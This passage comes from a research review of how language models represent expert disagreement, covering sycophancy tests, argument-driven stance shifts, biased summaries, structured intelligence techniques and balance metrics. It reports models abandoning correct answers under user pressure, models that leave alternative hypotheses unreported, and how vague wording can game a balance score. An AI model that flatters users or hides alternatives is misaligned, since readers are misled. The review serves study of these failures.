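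All six models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers did not systematically study models trained specifically to reason, but they included one, DeepSeek R1. Its scores were positive in all nine of its solo combinations. On the opinion questions without special instructions, it scored .050, the lowest of the six, compared with .116 for DeepSeek V3, from the same company. Training in reasoning may therefore reduce entrenchment without eliminating it, but one model is weak evidence for this.

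More recently, the research group Epoch AI (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models showed a similar habit of relying on their first attempts in research tasks. A model that stops early to save effort would behave the same way, so this does not show that the models' reasoning favored their first ideas.

### Giving way to the user

A model can also drop a well-supported answer because the user disagrees with it. This is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe. In November 2026, UNESCO (the UN's education and science agency) and University College London presented a study of AI and climate information that included a test for sycophancy.

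According to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN News story, researchers challenged answers that 15 models had got right. They first simply disagreed, then claimed to be experts, and finally offered fabricated evidence. Every model abandoned some of its correct answers, and a few agreed with plainly false statements, such as that something other than carbon dioxide is the main cause of global warming. Heath (2026) reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disagreed.

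Roughly eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement. That is a share of the changed answers, not of all the models' correct answers, but it is still the most troubling result. Fabricated evidence may simply have misled a model, but a user who says "I don't think that's right" gives it almost no reason to change its answer.

Training is a plausible cause, because a model trained on ratings will learn to agree if people rate agreement highly. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained five models to sound warmer. The retrained versions made more factual errors than the originals and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. So training a model to sound warm can make it sycophantic, even if nobody rewards it for agreeing.

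All these tests used claims with a known answer. On an unsettled question, a sycophantic model can give more space and better arguments to the side the user seems to favor without writing anything false. Two users with opposite views may then each receive a verdict for their own side. Researchers would have trouble detecting this by measuring accuracy, because neither verdict is known to be wrong.

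Sycophancy has not disappeared in newer models, but they seem to differ a lot. A study in *Science* found some sycophancy in all 11 leading systems it covered (Fortune, 2026). The UNESCO report does not break down its pressure test by model, so Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, ran a similar test on three popular chatbots, with 27 conversations about three false climate claims. None of the chatbots changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini opened every reply by saying the claim was still false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped saying so in five of its nine conversations, four of them right after the user claimed to be a climate scientist. Nine conversations per chatbot are too few to rank them, but the results suggest that chatbots can avoid giving way at once.

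### Answering, judging and debating

The same model may stay neutral when it answers a question and take a side when it judges other answers. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on questions that divide people, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste and political controversies. About a tenth of the questions were unsolved, such as whether parallel universes exist.

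The researchers gave the models three roles. As an answerer, a model could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. As a judge, it read short arguments for both sides, written by another copy of itself. It then either picked the better one or declared a tie, or scored each from 0 to 10. In debates, two copies argued for three rounds and a third decided the outcome. The models were fairly neutral as answerers but much more likely to take a stance as judges or in debates. The copies that decided the debates also tended to keep their initial stance, whatever the debaters wrote.

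However, a judge can prefer the better-argued essay without believing its conclusion. The experiment gives some support to this reading, since the quality of the reasoning and presentation strongly affected the judges' decisions. In a side test, GPT-4o gave bare answers such as "yes" and "no" very low scores and hardly favored either. But if a developer trains another model on such judgments, the training rewards whichever side the judge preferred, whatever the reason.

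The models that stayed neutral had "debatable" as an answer option. When the researchers left this option out in an early trial with GPT-4o, the model often picked a side. Users seldom list "debatable" among the possible answers, so the main results probably overstate how neutral these models were in ordinary use. The results are also weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because all five models were available by May 2025.

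### The arguments in the sources

When a model searches the web, the documents it finds can change its stance. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) measured this in *MillStone*, using 107 contested issues from a debate website run by Encyclopaedia Britannica. They asked nine models neutrally worded questions and had them choose one of two positions. Across trials, they supplied no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both.

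When given no arguments, models often strongly favored one side. In 222 of 575 model-issue pairs (38.6 per cent), at least 95 per cent of responses favored the same side. Every model always chose the position that AI benefits society. The models differed on other issues. Most models consistently called Ronald Reagan an effective president, but Claude Opus 4's responses were evenly split.

Supplying arguments changed the models' stances on many issues. Grok 3 was the most responsive, with a score 39 per cent above the median. But on some issues even one-sided arguments had no effect, and occasionally they shifted a model the opposite way. When Llama 3.1 8B was given only arguments against banning TikTok, its support for a ban rose by 12.2 per cent.

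When it had no arguments to read, Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side 83.3 per cent of the time on gun control, 68.9 per cent on sanctuary cities (cities that limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement) and 37.8 per cent on legal abortion. It refused much less often when given any arguments, even balanced ones. Balanced arguments provide no obvious new reason to prefer one side, so the drop is hard to explain as a response to evidence. Adding the arguments may have turned a request for the model's opinion into a request to assess texts, which would fit how the judges behaved in the experiment by Radharapu and colleagues.

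Triedman and Shmatikov worry that whoever controls an authoritative source can control a model's answer. They do not say that models should resist arguments, and a model that never changed its stance would be useless for weighing evidence. Their questions forced a choice between two positions, so the results do not show how often a model would have described both sides if allowed to. The study covers models from 2025 and earlier, including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and does not clearly indicate whether later models are easier or harder to sway.

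### Summaries that leave out the limits

A model can produce false certainty even when the user asks only for a summary. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models stated conclusions more broadly than the originals did, even when prompted for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did this in 26 to 73 per cent of cases.

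When a model shortens a text, it may leave out the details that limit the conclusion. Suppose one trial finds that a drug helped men over 60 for six weeks, and another finds that it did not help younger women over a year. The summaries "the drug works" and "the drug does not work" contradict each other, but the original findings do not. Omitting the limits can therefore suggest a disagreement that doesn't exist or hide a real one. It can also obscure what specialists disagree about, since those who accept both trials may disagree only about whether the results apply to other patients.

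Peters and Chin-Yee report that newer models tended to overgeneralize more than earlier ones, and the researchers found no other cause that was worse in newer models. The newest models they compared were from early 2025, such as ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the trend may not have continued.

### One hypothesis held, or one reported

Of these studies, *Verbalized Sampling* offers the best evidence that models can hold answers they do not report. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, the models kept choosing a few, such as California and Texas. The researchers then asked for states with a probability for each. Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities, averaged over ten trials, were close to each state's frequency in a large body of training text. In creative writing, the same kind of request made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse and recovered about two thirds of the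 base model's diversity. Diversity increased more in more capable models, so they may have been leaving out more alternatives.

Asking for probabilities may not be essential. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that just asking for all the answers worked about as well or better. But a longer list doesn't show that every item came from what the model had learned. A model asked for five positions will usually write five, and it may invent some to fill the list. The test with US states is more convincing because the researchers could compare the proportions with an outside record.

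Radharapu and colleagues put the same questions to the same models in different roles. A model that calls a question debatable in one role and gives a one-sided answer in another can evidently produce more than one assessment. The climate experiment is similar because each model gave the correct answer before abandoning it. But neither study measured how much probability the model assigned to each answer.

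Claude Opus 4's answers about Reagan split evenly when Triedman and Shmatikov repeated the question, which suggests that it held both positions. But a unanimous result on another issue cannot show that a model held only one, because a model that has to pick a side may choose the same one every time whether it thinks that side is 60 or 99 per cent likely to be right.

The Martingale Score cannot separate the two cases, because it uses only the confidence the model expresses in its text. A model could write an increasingly one-sided argument while still giving some probability to the other view. The summaries left out qualifications that were in the source text, but that omission alone does not show whether the model had taken them into account.

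To test how a model handles expert disagreement, researchers could ask it many times whether P equals NP, then ask what share of theorists holds each view. They could compare both results with Gasarch's 2019 poll, in which 88 per cent answered that P and NP differ. If the model always answered that they differ but put the dissenting share near 12 per cent, it would be leaving out a minority view that it can report when asked. Researchers would also need questions whose polls were not in the training data, because the model might have memorized Gasarch's figure.

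## Language models using intelligence techniques

Language models settle on one answer too early. Intelligence analysts do the same, which is why their agencies adopted structured techniques. Several developers have therefore tried having models carry out these techniques. This would remove one obstacle, the tedium of filling in a matrix of forty cells by hand. It is less clear that the result is better than what the model would have written without the techniques.

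### ACH in three stages

Roberts (2025), in *LLM SATs FTW*, a conference talk about structured analytic techniques (SATs), presented a simple program that runs ACH. The user enters a complex question, and the program sends requests to a language model in three stages:

1. One request asks for a list of hypotheses.
2. A set of requests asks for evidence for and against each hypothesis.
3. Another set asks the model to score each hypothesis on that evidence.

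The program then exports a spreadsheet for a person to review. Roberts, who teaches cybersecurity, tried it on the question of who was behind the XZ backdoor, malicious code hidden in widely used compression software.

Roberts says the techniques are hard to learn, take too long and work best in teams, so analysts often can't use them. To be useful, a model therefore only has to do better than the best person available, who may be a tired analyst working alone with only an hour. That standard is reasonable, but the talk reported no test of whether the program meets it.

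When one model carries out all three stages, the results are not independent. If the model treats a hypothesis as unlikely, it may leave it off the list, and the later stages will then gather no evidence about it. If the model does list the hypothesis, it may still produce few arguments for it and then give it a low score. For this reason, Heuer wanted analysts with different perspectives to draw up the list. Using a different model for each stage would help, though perhaps not much, because models tend to give similar answers.

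In the second stage, the model writes the evidence from memory unless the program also searches documents. It can therefore invent an item or list one often-repeated claim twice in different words, and ACH would then count that claim twice.

The amount of evidence can also distort the ranking, because ACH adds up only the negative ratings. If the model writes five objections to hypothesis A and three to hypothesis B, and rates each one −1, A scores −5 and B scores −3, so B ranks higher. But the model may have found more objections to A only because more people have written about it, in which case B would rank higher just for being less well known.

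A program that collects a separate list of evidence for each hypothesis can lose the item-by-item comparison that shows which evidence is diagnostic, unless the third stage rates every item against all the hypotheses. The three stages also omit several of Heuer's later steps, such as checking how much the conclusion depends on a few items and naming events that would change it, so the person who opens the spreadsheet has to do them.

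Roberts showed a second program that reads a report and lists its key assumptions. For a report on North Korean IT workers' involvement in cybercrime, one of the assumptions it listed was that these workers are involved in cybercrime, which is the report's argument rather than a premise behind it. This is only one example, but researchers who graded other models found a similar weakness.

### A benchmark for hypotheses

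The largest test so far, *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026), gave 15 language models 988 cases in which the facts were available but the conclusion was missing. In a typical problem of this kind, a company's servers start failing, the logs are incomplete, and the model has to propose causes worth investigating.

The researchers made the cases from finished documents, such as journal articles, accident reports and engineers' accounts of system failures. One AI agent rewrote each document to remove the conclusion and anything that revealed it, and another checked the result. Experts then reviewed 60 of the cases and found that 92 per cent met every criterion.

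Each model answered every case in two ways. In the baseline condition, it wrote its hypotheses in a single pass. In the other, it could choose from 12 structured techniques, including ACH and brainstorming, and run several in sequence before answering. Another language model compared the answers in pairs, on criteria such as how well the facts supported the hypotheses and how many distinct directions they covered. It judged each pair twice, with the order reversed, because such judges can favor whichever answer comes first. The researchers converted the results into ratings centered on 1,500, like chess ratings.

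The techniques helped some models and harmed others. Kimi K2.5, the weakest model, gained 88 points and won 21 per cent of its comparisons, up from 12 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest, lost 58 points and won 57 per cent, down from 72 per cent. Across all 15 models, the average change was about zero.

That average hides a pattern, which becomes visible when the published ratings are split by subject:

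| Subject | Hypotheses requested | Models that improved | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical science | One | 2 of 15 | −34 |
| Machine learning | One | 5 of 15 | −17 |
| Social science | One | 4 of 15 | −25 |
| Financial analysis | Several | 11 of 15 | +24 |
| IT operations | Several | 10 of 15 | +13 |
| Safety investigation | Several | 12 of 15 | +38 |

The techniques tended to help when a model could submit several hypotheses and to hurt when it had to choose one. This makes sense because most of them produce and compare alternatives, which is of little use to a model that must discard all but one. But the subjects differed too, so the number of hypotheses may not be the cause. The lower half of the table is more relevant to reporting a disagreement.

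Zhong and colleagues also read some of the models' working and found a failure they call candidate compression, in which a model identifies several plausible explanations in its intermediate analysis but submits a much narrower set. This is direct evidence that a model can produce alternatives without reporting them. A simple check would be to compare the final answer with the working and find out what happened to each missing hypothesis.

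The ratings deserve some caution. When the same judge graded each answer separately from 1 to 5, Kimi K2.5 scored slightly lower with the techniques (4.02) than without them (4.08), although it had gained more than any other model in the paired comparisons. Human experts who judged 1,500 of the pairs ranked the models in nearly the same order as the AI judge overall, but agreed with it much less in biomedicine. The study also did not test models doing the same amount of extra work without the techniques, so some of the gains may have come from the extra work alone.

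The benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of ACH, because models chose their own techniques. It also doesn't measure whether a hypothesis was true or whether any expert held it, so a model could do well by inventing five sensible explanations that no specialist has defended. Those explanations would be useful to an investigator but misleading in an account of what experts think.

### Grading models as analysts

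According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the university's John Borek and Seth Marcotte graded the output of Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot on the scale that ODNI uses to evaluate intelligence products, and compared the results with human analysts' work. ODNI supported the research.

The models got their highest ratings for analyzing alternatives, explaining relevance, and arguing clearly and logically. They struggled to describe the quality and credibility of sources, express uncertainty, and separate facts from assumptions and judgments. The university's summary gives no scores or model versions, so it doesn't show how large these gaps were or whether newer models have closed them.

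The pattern is still worrying for anyone who wants a model to report a disagreement. The model needs to list the alternatives and tell readers how much support each one has. The second task is harder, and it depends on the qualities the models handled worst. If one hypothesis rests on a laboratory record and another on a rumor, a well-argued page that calls both sources "reports" will make the hypotheses look equally well supported.

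The grades may be less trustworthy than they look. Van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale*, questioned whether two assessors would give the same report the same grade (reliability) and whether a high grade means good analysis (validity). A grader can quickly see that a report has a section on alternatives, but checking whether they were the right ones takes much more work. This difference benefits fluent writers, whether human or AI.

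### A threshold for commitment

Some researchers would rather change when a system is allowed to answer. In *Analytic Abduction*, Pareschi (2026) proposes a framework in which explanations stay open until they meet explicit conditions. Abduction means reasoning from an observation to what would explain it, as a doctor does with symptoms.

The system starts with a complex event, such as an outbreak, and a library of factors that might have contributed to it. A language model proposes combinations of factors, called causal clusters, each of which is a candidate explanation. To see how well a factor fits the event, the system converts the factor and each observation into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are, much as Jiang and colleagues compared models' responses. In the simplest version, the fit of factor f is

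fit(f) = (1/m) × the sum of similarity(f, oⱼ) × salience(oⱼ) over the m observations oⱼ.

Salience is a weight from 0 to 1 for how prominent an observation is. If a factor has a similarity of 0.8 to an observation with salience 1 and a similarity of 0.4 to another with salience 0.5, its fit is (0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.5.

Two parameters then determine how the system treats the explanations. The first, κ, runs from −1 to 1 and represents whether two factors or explanations reinforce each other (positive) or weaken each other (negative). The second, τ, is the commitment threshold. An explanation that scores 0.7 is good enough to act on if τ is 0.6, but if τ is 0.8 it stays suspended as a plausible explanation. Pareschi would set τ higher where a wrong conclusion would be much worse than further investigation.

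A separation condition, also governed by τ, determines which explanations warrant commitment and which the system should keep in suspense. When several explanations are plausible and the evidence does not yet distinguish between them, the system outputs what Pareschi calls a suspended decomposition, which sets out the plausible explanations, how they compete, why none warrants commitment, and what evidence would decide between them. ODNI's 2021 assessment of COVID-19's origins had much the same contents. Pareschi argues that an explicit record like this also protects a group of people and AI systems from following whichever member first sounds confident.

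The framework's weak point is its measure of fit. Two texts can be close in meaning without one being evidence for the other, and a sentence that denies a claim uses much the same words as one that asserts it. Pareschi notes that developers could substitute a method better at recognizing contradictions. Even so, similarity does not measure how probable an observation would be under each explanation, which Bayes' rule requires. The framework also assumes that the library already contains the right factors, so, like ACH, it depends on the initial list.

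Someone also has to choose τ, and Pareschi leaves that to institutional decision-makers. If τ is too high, the system will keep presenting settled questions as open, and if it is too low, the system will give verdicts too early. According to Erdman, CIA leaders told their analysts to pick an origin for COVID-19. Leaders who wanted the same from this system could lower τ, though the lower value would at least be on record.

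Pareschi demonstrates the proposed method on an epidemic and on a cyberattack by an adversary who tries to mislead the analyst, but these demonstrations do not test whether people reach better conclusions with it.

### An argument map with two judgments

*GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system that leaves the decision to commit to a conclusion with the analyst. The system uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of an argument, which the paper illustrates with a city debating bike lanes. The claim is that the city should add protected lanes. The grounds are that streets with such lanes have fewer injuries. The warrant, which makes those grounds relevant to the claim, is that safer infrastructure reduces crashes, and its backing is safety research. A qualifier limits the claim to busy streets, and a rebuttal is that the claim fails where a lane would block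 ambulances.

Stating the warrant, the assumption that links evidence to a conclusion, helps to locate a disagreement. Two people may accept the same injury figures and differ only over the warrant, which an ordinary summary might omit because neither of them wrote it down.

A language model extracts these parts from a set of documents and links each one to its source. The analyst builds an argument from them on an editable map. The model can suggest additions, but they enter the map only if the analyst accepts them. To compare rival claims, the system builds an ACH-style matrix. The model marks whether each item supports or counts against each claim, and the items that best distinguish the claims come first. The analyst can overrule any mark, or set an item aside to see how the comparison changes.

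In one of the researchers' scenarios, an analyst asks whether the United States can end its shortfall in rare-earth magnets within five years. The analyst enters two judgments, that it can and that it cannot, and compares them using five public assessments. Neither judgment gets much support. Most of the evidence describes conditions that both sides accept, such as dependence on China and limited processing capacity. The answer depends on whether the United States and its allies can expand processing and manufacturing fast enough, so the analyst records milestones to watch and gives no verdict. This explains the crux of the disagreement well, which a long list of evidence could easily have hidden.

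Another scenario shows how counting evidence can mislead. A researcher examines the claim that a redesigned cancer drug helps patients when added to an existing treatment, and finds 16 items of evidence in favor and 4 against, but 12 of the 16 come from studies in mice. In the clinical trial, 27.7 per cent of patients responded to the combination, compared with 36 per cent on the existing treatment alone. The researcher therefore narrows the claim to mice.

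Because the developers wrote these scenarios themselves, the examples show what the system can do but not how often it succeeds. To get outside opinions, Vink and colleagues gave hour-long guided demonstrations to four professionals in consulting, product development, law and immunology. None worked in intelligence, and the sessions did not compare GroundWork with a chatbot or any other tool.

The four found the parts of the argument familiar but said that the map left out much of what gives evidence its weight. The lawyer explained that a higher court's ruling can outweigh any number of lower-court rulings. The immunologist gave less weight to papers that had not been peer reviewed. Gemini and Copilot handled such judgments about sources badly in New Hampshire. Vink and colleagues suggest that models should bring up these details and let experts decide how much they matter. The consultant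 said they came to understand documents by sorting through them, and worried that a ready-made structure would take this away.

### Caution and haste in the agencies

The CIA is adopting AI before better evidence is available. Its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency has more than 300 AI projects and recently produced its first AI-assisted intelligence report, according to SCSP's conference account, *AI+Intelligence Summit*. Ellis also plans to put AI "co-workers" on all the agency's analytic platforms to help draft assessments and find patterns, according to *CIA Moves to Embed AI Across Intelligence Workflows*. Officers would still make the final judgments.

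Contributors to the CIA's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*, disagree about the pace. A June 2026 article in the journal warned that generative AI produces many convincing but wrong hypotheses, which analysts may trust because they sound authoritative. It also raised the concern that AI would push analysts toward mainstream interpretations, and recommended disclosing what the AI contributed, preserving human dissent and using several models. The benchmark does not measure how common such hypotheses are, because its judge never checked which hypotheses turned out to be true.

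In *Judgment Under Tempo*, published in the same journal, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms reward work that is fast and easy to read, which gradually makes restraint harder to sustain. The damage rarely appears as an immediate mistake. An analyst who writes "we can't tell yet" works more slowly and is less satisfying to read than one who gives an answer, and a model that drafts confident prose in seconds widens that gap.

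Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, is more worried about delay. *Software-Defined Intelligence* calls for new investments and policies, and warns that without change the agencies may become obsolete before they notice. An earlier article in the journal, *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), proposed that teams of people and machines should collect, analyze and distribute intelligence at the same time instead of in sequence. These positions are less opposed than they sound, since an agency could adopt AI quickly and still require it to record dissent. But testing such a requirement takes time, which the advocates of speed think the agencies lack.

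The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* makes the best argument for adoption as far as disagreement is concerned. It points out that finished reports usually omit the hypotheses analysts considered and the source biases they weighed. With AI tools, analysts could record each step and give readers a searchable log. Such a log would have helped with the 2023 COVID-19 report, which gave the agencies' positions without their reasons. It would have helped less with the 2002 Iraq estimate, which included a dissent that went largely unread. Busy officials would probably ask a model to summarize the log, and the summary could omit the minority view.

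## Measuring whether an answer represents the disagreement

A summary can drop a minority view and still read well, so a reader who sees only the summary is unlikely to notice. Researchers have built several measures to detect such omissions. Most compare an answer with a reference, such as a list of the positions people hold or a set of documents.

### One answer, three scores

Suppose 20 experts have studied a question. Twelve hold position A, six hold B and two hold C. A language model's answer gives 40 per cent of its space to A, 40 per cent to B and 20 per cent to D, which none of them holds.

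Two of the scores come from Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on how models represent disagreement:

coverage = positions shared by the answer and the experts ÷ positions the experts hold

validity = positions shared by the answer and the experts ÷ positions in the answer

The experts hold three positions and the answer contains three, but only A and B appear in both, so coverage and validity are both 2/3. Both scores are necessary because a model could reach full coverage by listing every position it can generate.

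Neither score depends on how many experts hold each position. For that, a researcher can use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between each position's share of the experts and its share of the space:

½ × (|0.60 − 0.40| + |0.30 − 0.40| + |0.10 − 0| + |0 − 0.20|) = 0.30

The writer would have to reassign 30 per cent of the text to match the experts' shares. The table compares this answer with three others.

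| Share of space | Coverage | Validity | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 40%, B 40%, D 20% | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0.30 |
| A 70%, B 30% | 2/3 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A 50%, B 40%, C 10% | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| A, B and C one third each | 1 | 1 | 0.27 |

The second and third answers are equally far from the experts' shares, but one leaves out C and the other only gives A too little space. Wu and Bodhwani use a similar example to argue that researchers should report missing minority positions separately from the overall distance.

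The scores also depend on how the positions are divided. If A's supporters hold two distinct versions of it and the answer describes both, counting them separately raises the answer's coverage from 2/3 to 3/4 without any change to its text. The expert shares are uncertain too. If the 20 experts are a random sample of a large field, the share of the field that holds C could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent.

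### Is space a fair proxy for weight?

The number of words an answer gives each position is easy to count, and a very uneven split is a warning sign. But an unfamiliar position may need more explanation than a familiar one, even if few experts hold it. It is also unclear how to count a paragraph that describes a position only to refute it.

A writer can also convey weight by stating how many experts hold each position. The fourth answer in the table gives the three positions equal space and has a distance of 0.27. If it also says that 12 experts hold A, six hold B and two hold C, the reader knows how they divide. The second answer never mentions C but has a much smaller distance, so a measure based on space rates the less informative answer as better.

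Wu and Bodhwani instead apply the distance to how often a model gives each answer to a survey question. They warn that a model's internal probabilities, its sampled answers and the percentages it reports can all differ, so researchers should not treat them as interchangeable. The space an answer gives each view may differ from all three. A better test of a written answer might be to ask readers how they think the 20 experts divide, then use the same formula to compare their estimates with the true shares. This would take more work than counting words, but it would also pick up the effects of word choice and order.

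### Answers with only one side

A simpler measure checks only whether an answer contains both sides. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied it to AI search engines and to deep-research systems, which search the web in many steps and write a long report with citations. The test used 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out arguments on contested issues. A language model split each answer into statements and labeled each for, against or neutral towards the view implied in the question. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement for that view and one against.

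The researchers collected these results in August 2025:

| Deep-research system | One-sided answers | One-sided and very confident | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 15.2% | 12.5% |
| YouChat | 63.1% | 19.6% | 74.6% |
| Perplexity | 63.1% | 5.6% | 97.5% |
| Gemini | 80.1% | 11.2% | 53.6% |
| Copilot | 94.8% | 0.0% | 90.2% |

Copilot's answers were almost always one-sided, but none used very confident language, so cautious wording is no evidence that an answer includes the other side. The last column matters too, because a model can make an answer look balanced by adding arguments that its sources do not contain.

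A single opposing statement is enough to pass this test, and GPT-5's reports averaged about 142 statements. The invented answer about A, B and D would pass if A and B were opposite sides. Because the test is so easy to pass, the real imbalance may be worse than the figures indicate.

But many of the questions asked for only one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A system that lists reasons has done what the user asked, although a careful answer would also mention that experts dispute the premise. The figures therefore probably overstate how one-sided the systems would be on neutral questions.

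Venkit and colleagues also give an example in which GPT-5 was asked about the same debate in two opposite framings and each time gave a one-sided answer that agreed with the question. Other researchers found the same sycophancy when users objected to correct answers. Asking every question in both framings would be a useful test in itself, because a system that reports a disagreement faithfully should name the same positions each time.

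### Reports based on one-sided reading

A report can summarize its sources accurately and still mislead if the system read mostly one side. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures this imbalance. It scores each document in a fixed pool from −1 to 1, based on which side the document supports and how strongly, then compares the pool's average with the average for the documents the system read. If five of ten documents fully support a claim (1) and five fully oppose it (−1), the pool's average is 0. A system that reads three supporting documents and one opposing one gets an average of 0.5, even if it cites all four correctly.

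The main test used 200 medical questions with 3,169 studies, and two fairly small language models that searched in four rounds. The average of the studies the models read differed from the pool's average by 0.17. The researchers then changed only the order of the search results, putting either the supporting or the opposing studies first. This moved the average of the studies the models read by 0.24.

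Xiao and colleagues also propose a correction that gives more weight to documents the system was unlikely to pick. Suppose a pool has one supporting document, scored 1, and one opposing document, scored −1, so its average is 0. If a system reads only one document per search and picks the supporting one 80 per cent of the time, the average score of what it reads over many searches is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The correction divides each document's score by the number of documents in the pool times the chance of picking that document. The supporting document then counts as 1 ÷ (2 × 0.8) = 0.625 and the opposing one as −1 ÷ (2 × 0.2) = −2.5. The average over many searches becomes 0.8 × 0.625 − 0.2 × 2.5 = 0, the same as the pool's average.

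A single corrected result can still be far off, such as −2.5, which is outside the scale. The researchers therefore pull it toward a prediction made for the whole pool before the search. In the medical test, this reduced the error from 0.17 to 0.16 and the effect of the order from 0.24 to 0.15. With a publicly available research agent and 36 debate topics, the correction reduced the error by 60 per cent and the effect of the order by 87 per cent.

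The correction improves the auditor's estimate but doesn't change the report the user gets. The correction also requires the full pool of documents and a record of how likely the system was to choose each one, which outsiders will seldom have for a commercial product. By default, every document counts equally, so ten articles that repeat one study count ten times. The researchers say an auditor could set different weights in advance to prevent this.

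### Checking each claim against each source

Many tests of factual accuracy treat a claim as supported if any source supports it, even if others contradict it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, check every claim in an answer against every source separately. A language model labels each source as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The researchers then calculate two scores, and lower is better for both:

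count score = claims with at least one supporting and one contradicting source ÷ all claims

ratio score = average over all claims of (contradicting sources ÷ (supporting + contradicting sources))

If three sources support a claim and one contradicts it, the claim counts fully toward the first score and counts as 1/4 in the average for the second.

The researchers used the scores to test whether models write more balanced reports when asked to. They took 100 questions on which web pages disagreed, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, and had models use those pages to write a three-paragraph report on each question. In one prompt, they did not mention disagreement. In another, they asked the model to be cautious and acknowledge conflicts. In the most detailed prompt, they told it to avoid definite claims unless the sources agreed, attribute information, and point out conflicts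 explicitly.

| Model | Count score, basic prompt | Asked for balance | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

For GPT-5.4-Mini, even the detailed rules reduced the share of disputed claims by only about one in a hundred. For Qwen3-32B, they made the score worse.

The measure may be part of the reason the detailed rules did not help. Suppose a report says that one designer recommends infinite scrolling and another advises against it. This is a faithful account of the disagreement, but the software may split it into two claims, each of which takes a side that some sources contradict. Liu and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation and describe the results as suggestive rather than conclusive. People could settle the matter by reading the reports and judging how balanced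 they are.

A vague sentence can have the opposite problem and score too well. The researchers count a source as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it, because they want to reward claims that include exceptions. Suppose two sources recommend infinite scrolling and two advise against it. The scores for four possible sentences would then be roughly as follows:

| Sentence | Supporting | Contradicting | Count score | Ratio score |
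|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Infinite scrolling is good design." | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "It suits some sites but frustrates some users." | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "There is a lot to consider with infinite scrolling." | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Two designers recommend it and two advise against it," split into two claims | 2 for each | 2 for each | 1 | 0.5 |

The third sentence gets a perfect score although it gives almost no information, while the fourth, the most informative, scores as badly as the first. So a model can improve its score by being vague.

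Requiring full support would not close this gap, because no source contradicts the vague sentence under either rule. When the researchers compared the two rules on 100 examples, accuracy at detecting conflicts was 92 per cent with partial support and 93 per cent without it. But the benchmark consists mostly of specific claims, so this comparison provides little evidence about vague ones. The models in the prompting experiment do not seem to have benefited much from the gap, since instructions to hedge hardly lowered their scores. The gap would matter more if developers trained models to get low scores.

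The scores also give every source equal weight. If a conspiracy website contradicts a medical review, the review's conclusion counts as disputed, and an answer that rightly ignores the website scores lower.

### The share of viewpoints represented

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measure coverage by asking people whether an answer represents their view. Overton pluralism is the aim that a single answer should include every position in the Overton window, the range of positions that a society considers reasonable. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, has 60 questions on subjects such as politics, work, religion and family.

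The researchers recruited 1,208 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, sex, ethnicity and party. Each participant answered three questions in their own words and voted on whether they agreed with other people's answers. They also rated, from 1 to 5, how well answers from eight language models represented their view. Software grouped participants who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. An answer covered a viewpoint if that group's average rating of the answer was at least 4.

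coverage = viewpoints covered ÷ all viewpoints

A weighted version counts each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. An answer that covers only the largest (61 per cent of participants) and a mixed one (5 per cent) scores 2/6, or 0.33, without weights and 0.66 with them. In the example with 20 experts, the invented answer would score 0.67 without weights and 0.90 with them, so weighting reduces the penalty for omitting C. D would not lower either score, because OvertonBench does not measure validity.

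The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 over the 60 questions. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the score to only 0.69. The average weighted score was 0.48. A model that covered only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 did better. So the models often failed to cover even the most common viewpoint, though the researchers suggest that members of large groups may differ more in how they rate the same answer.

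The models' rankings depended heavily on the questions. OpenAI's o4-mini did best on the 15 political questions but had the lowest weighted score on the other 45. DeepSeek V3 had the lowest unweighted score on the political questions and the highest weighted score on the others. A model's score on these subjects is therefore a poor guide to how well it would report a dispute in medicine or mathematics.

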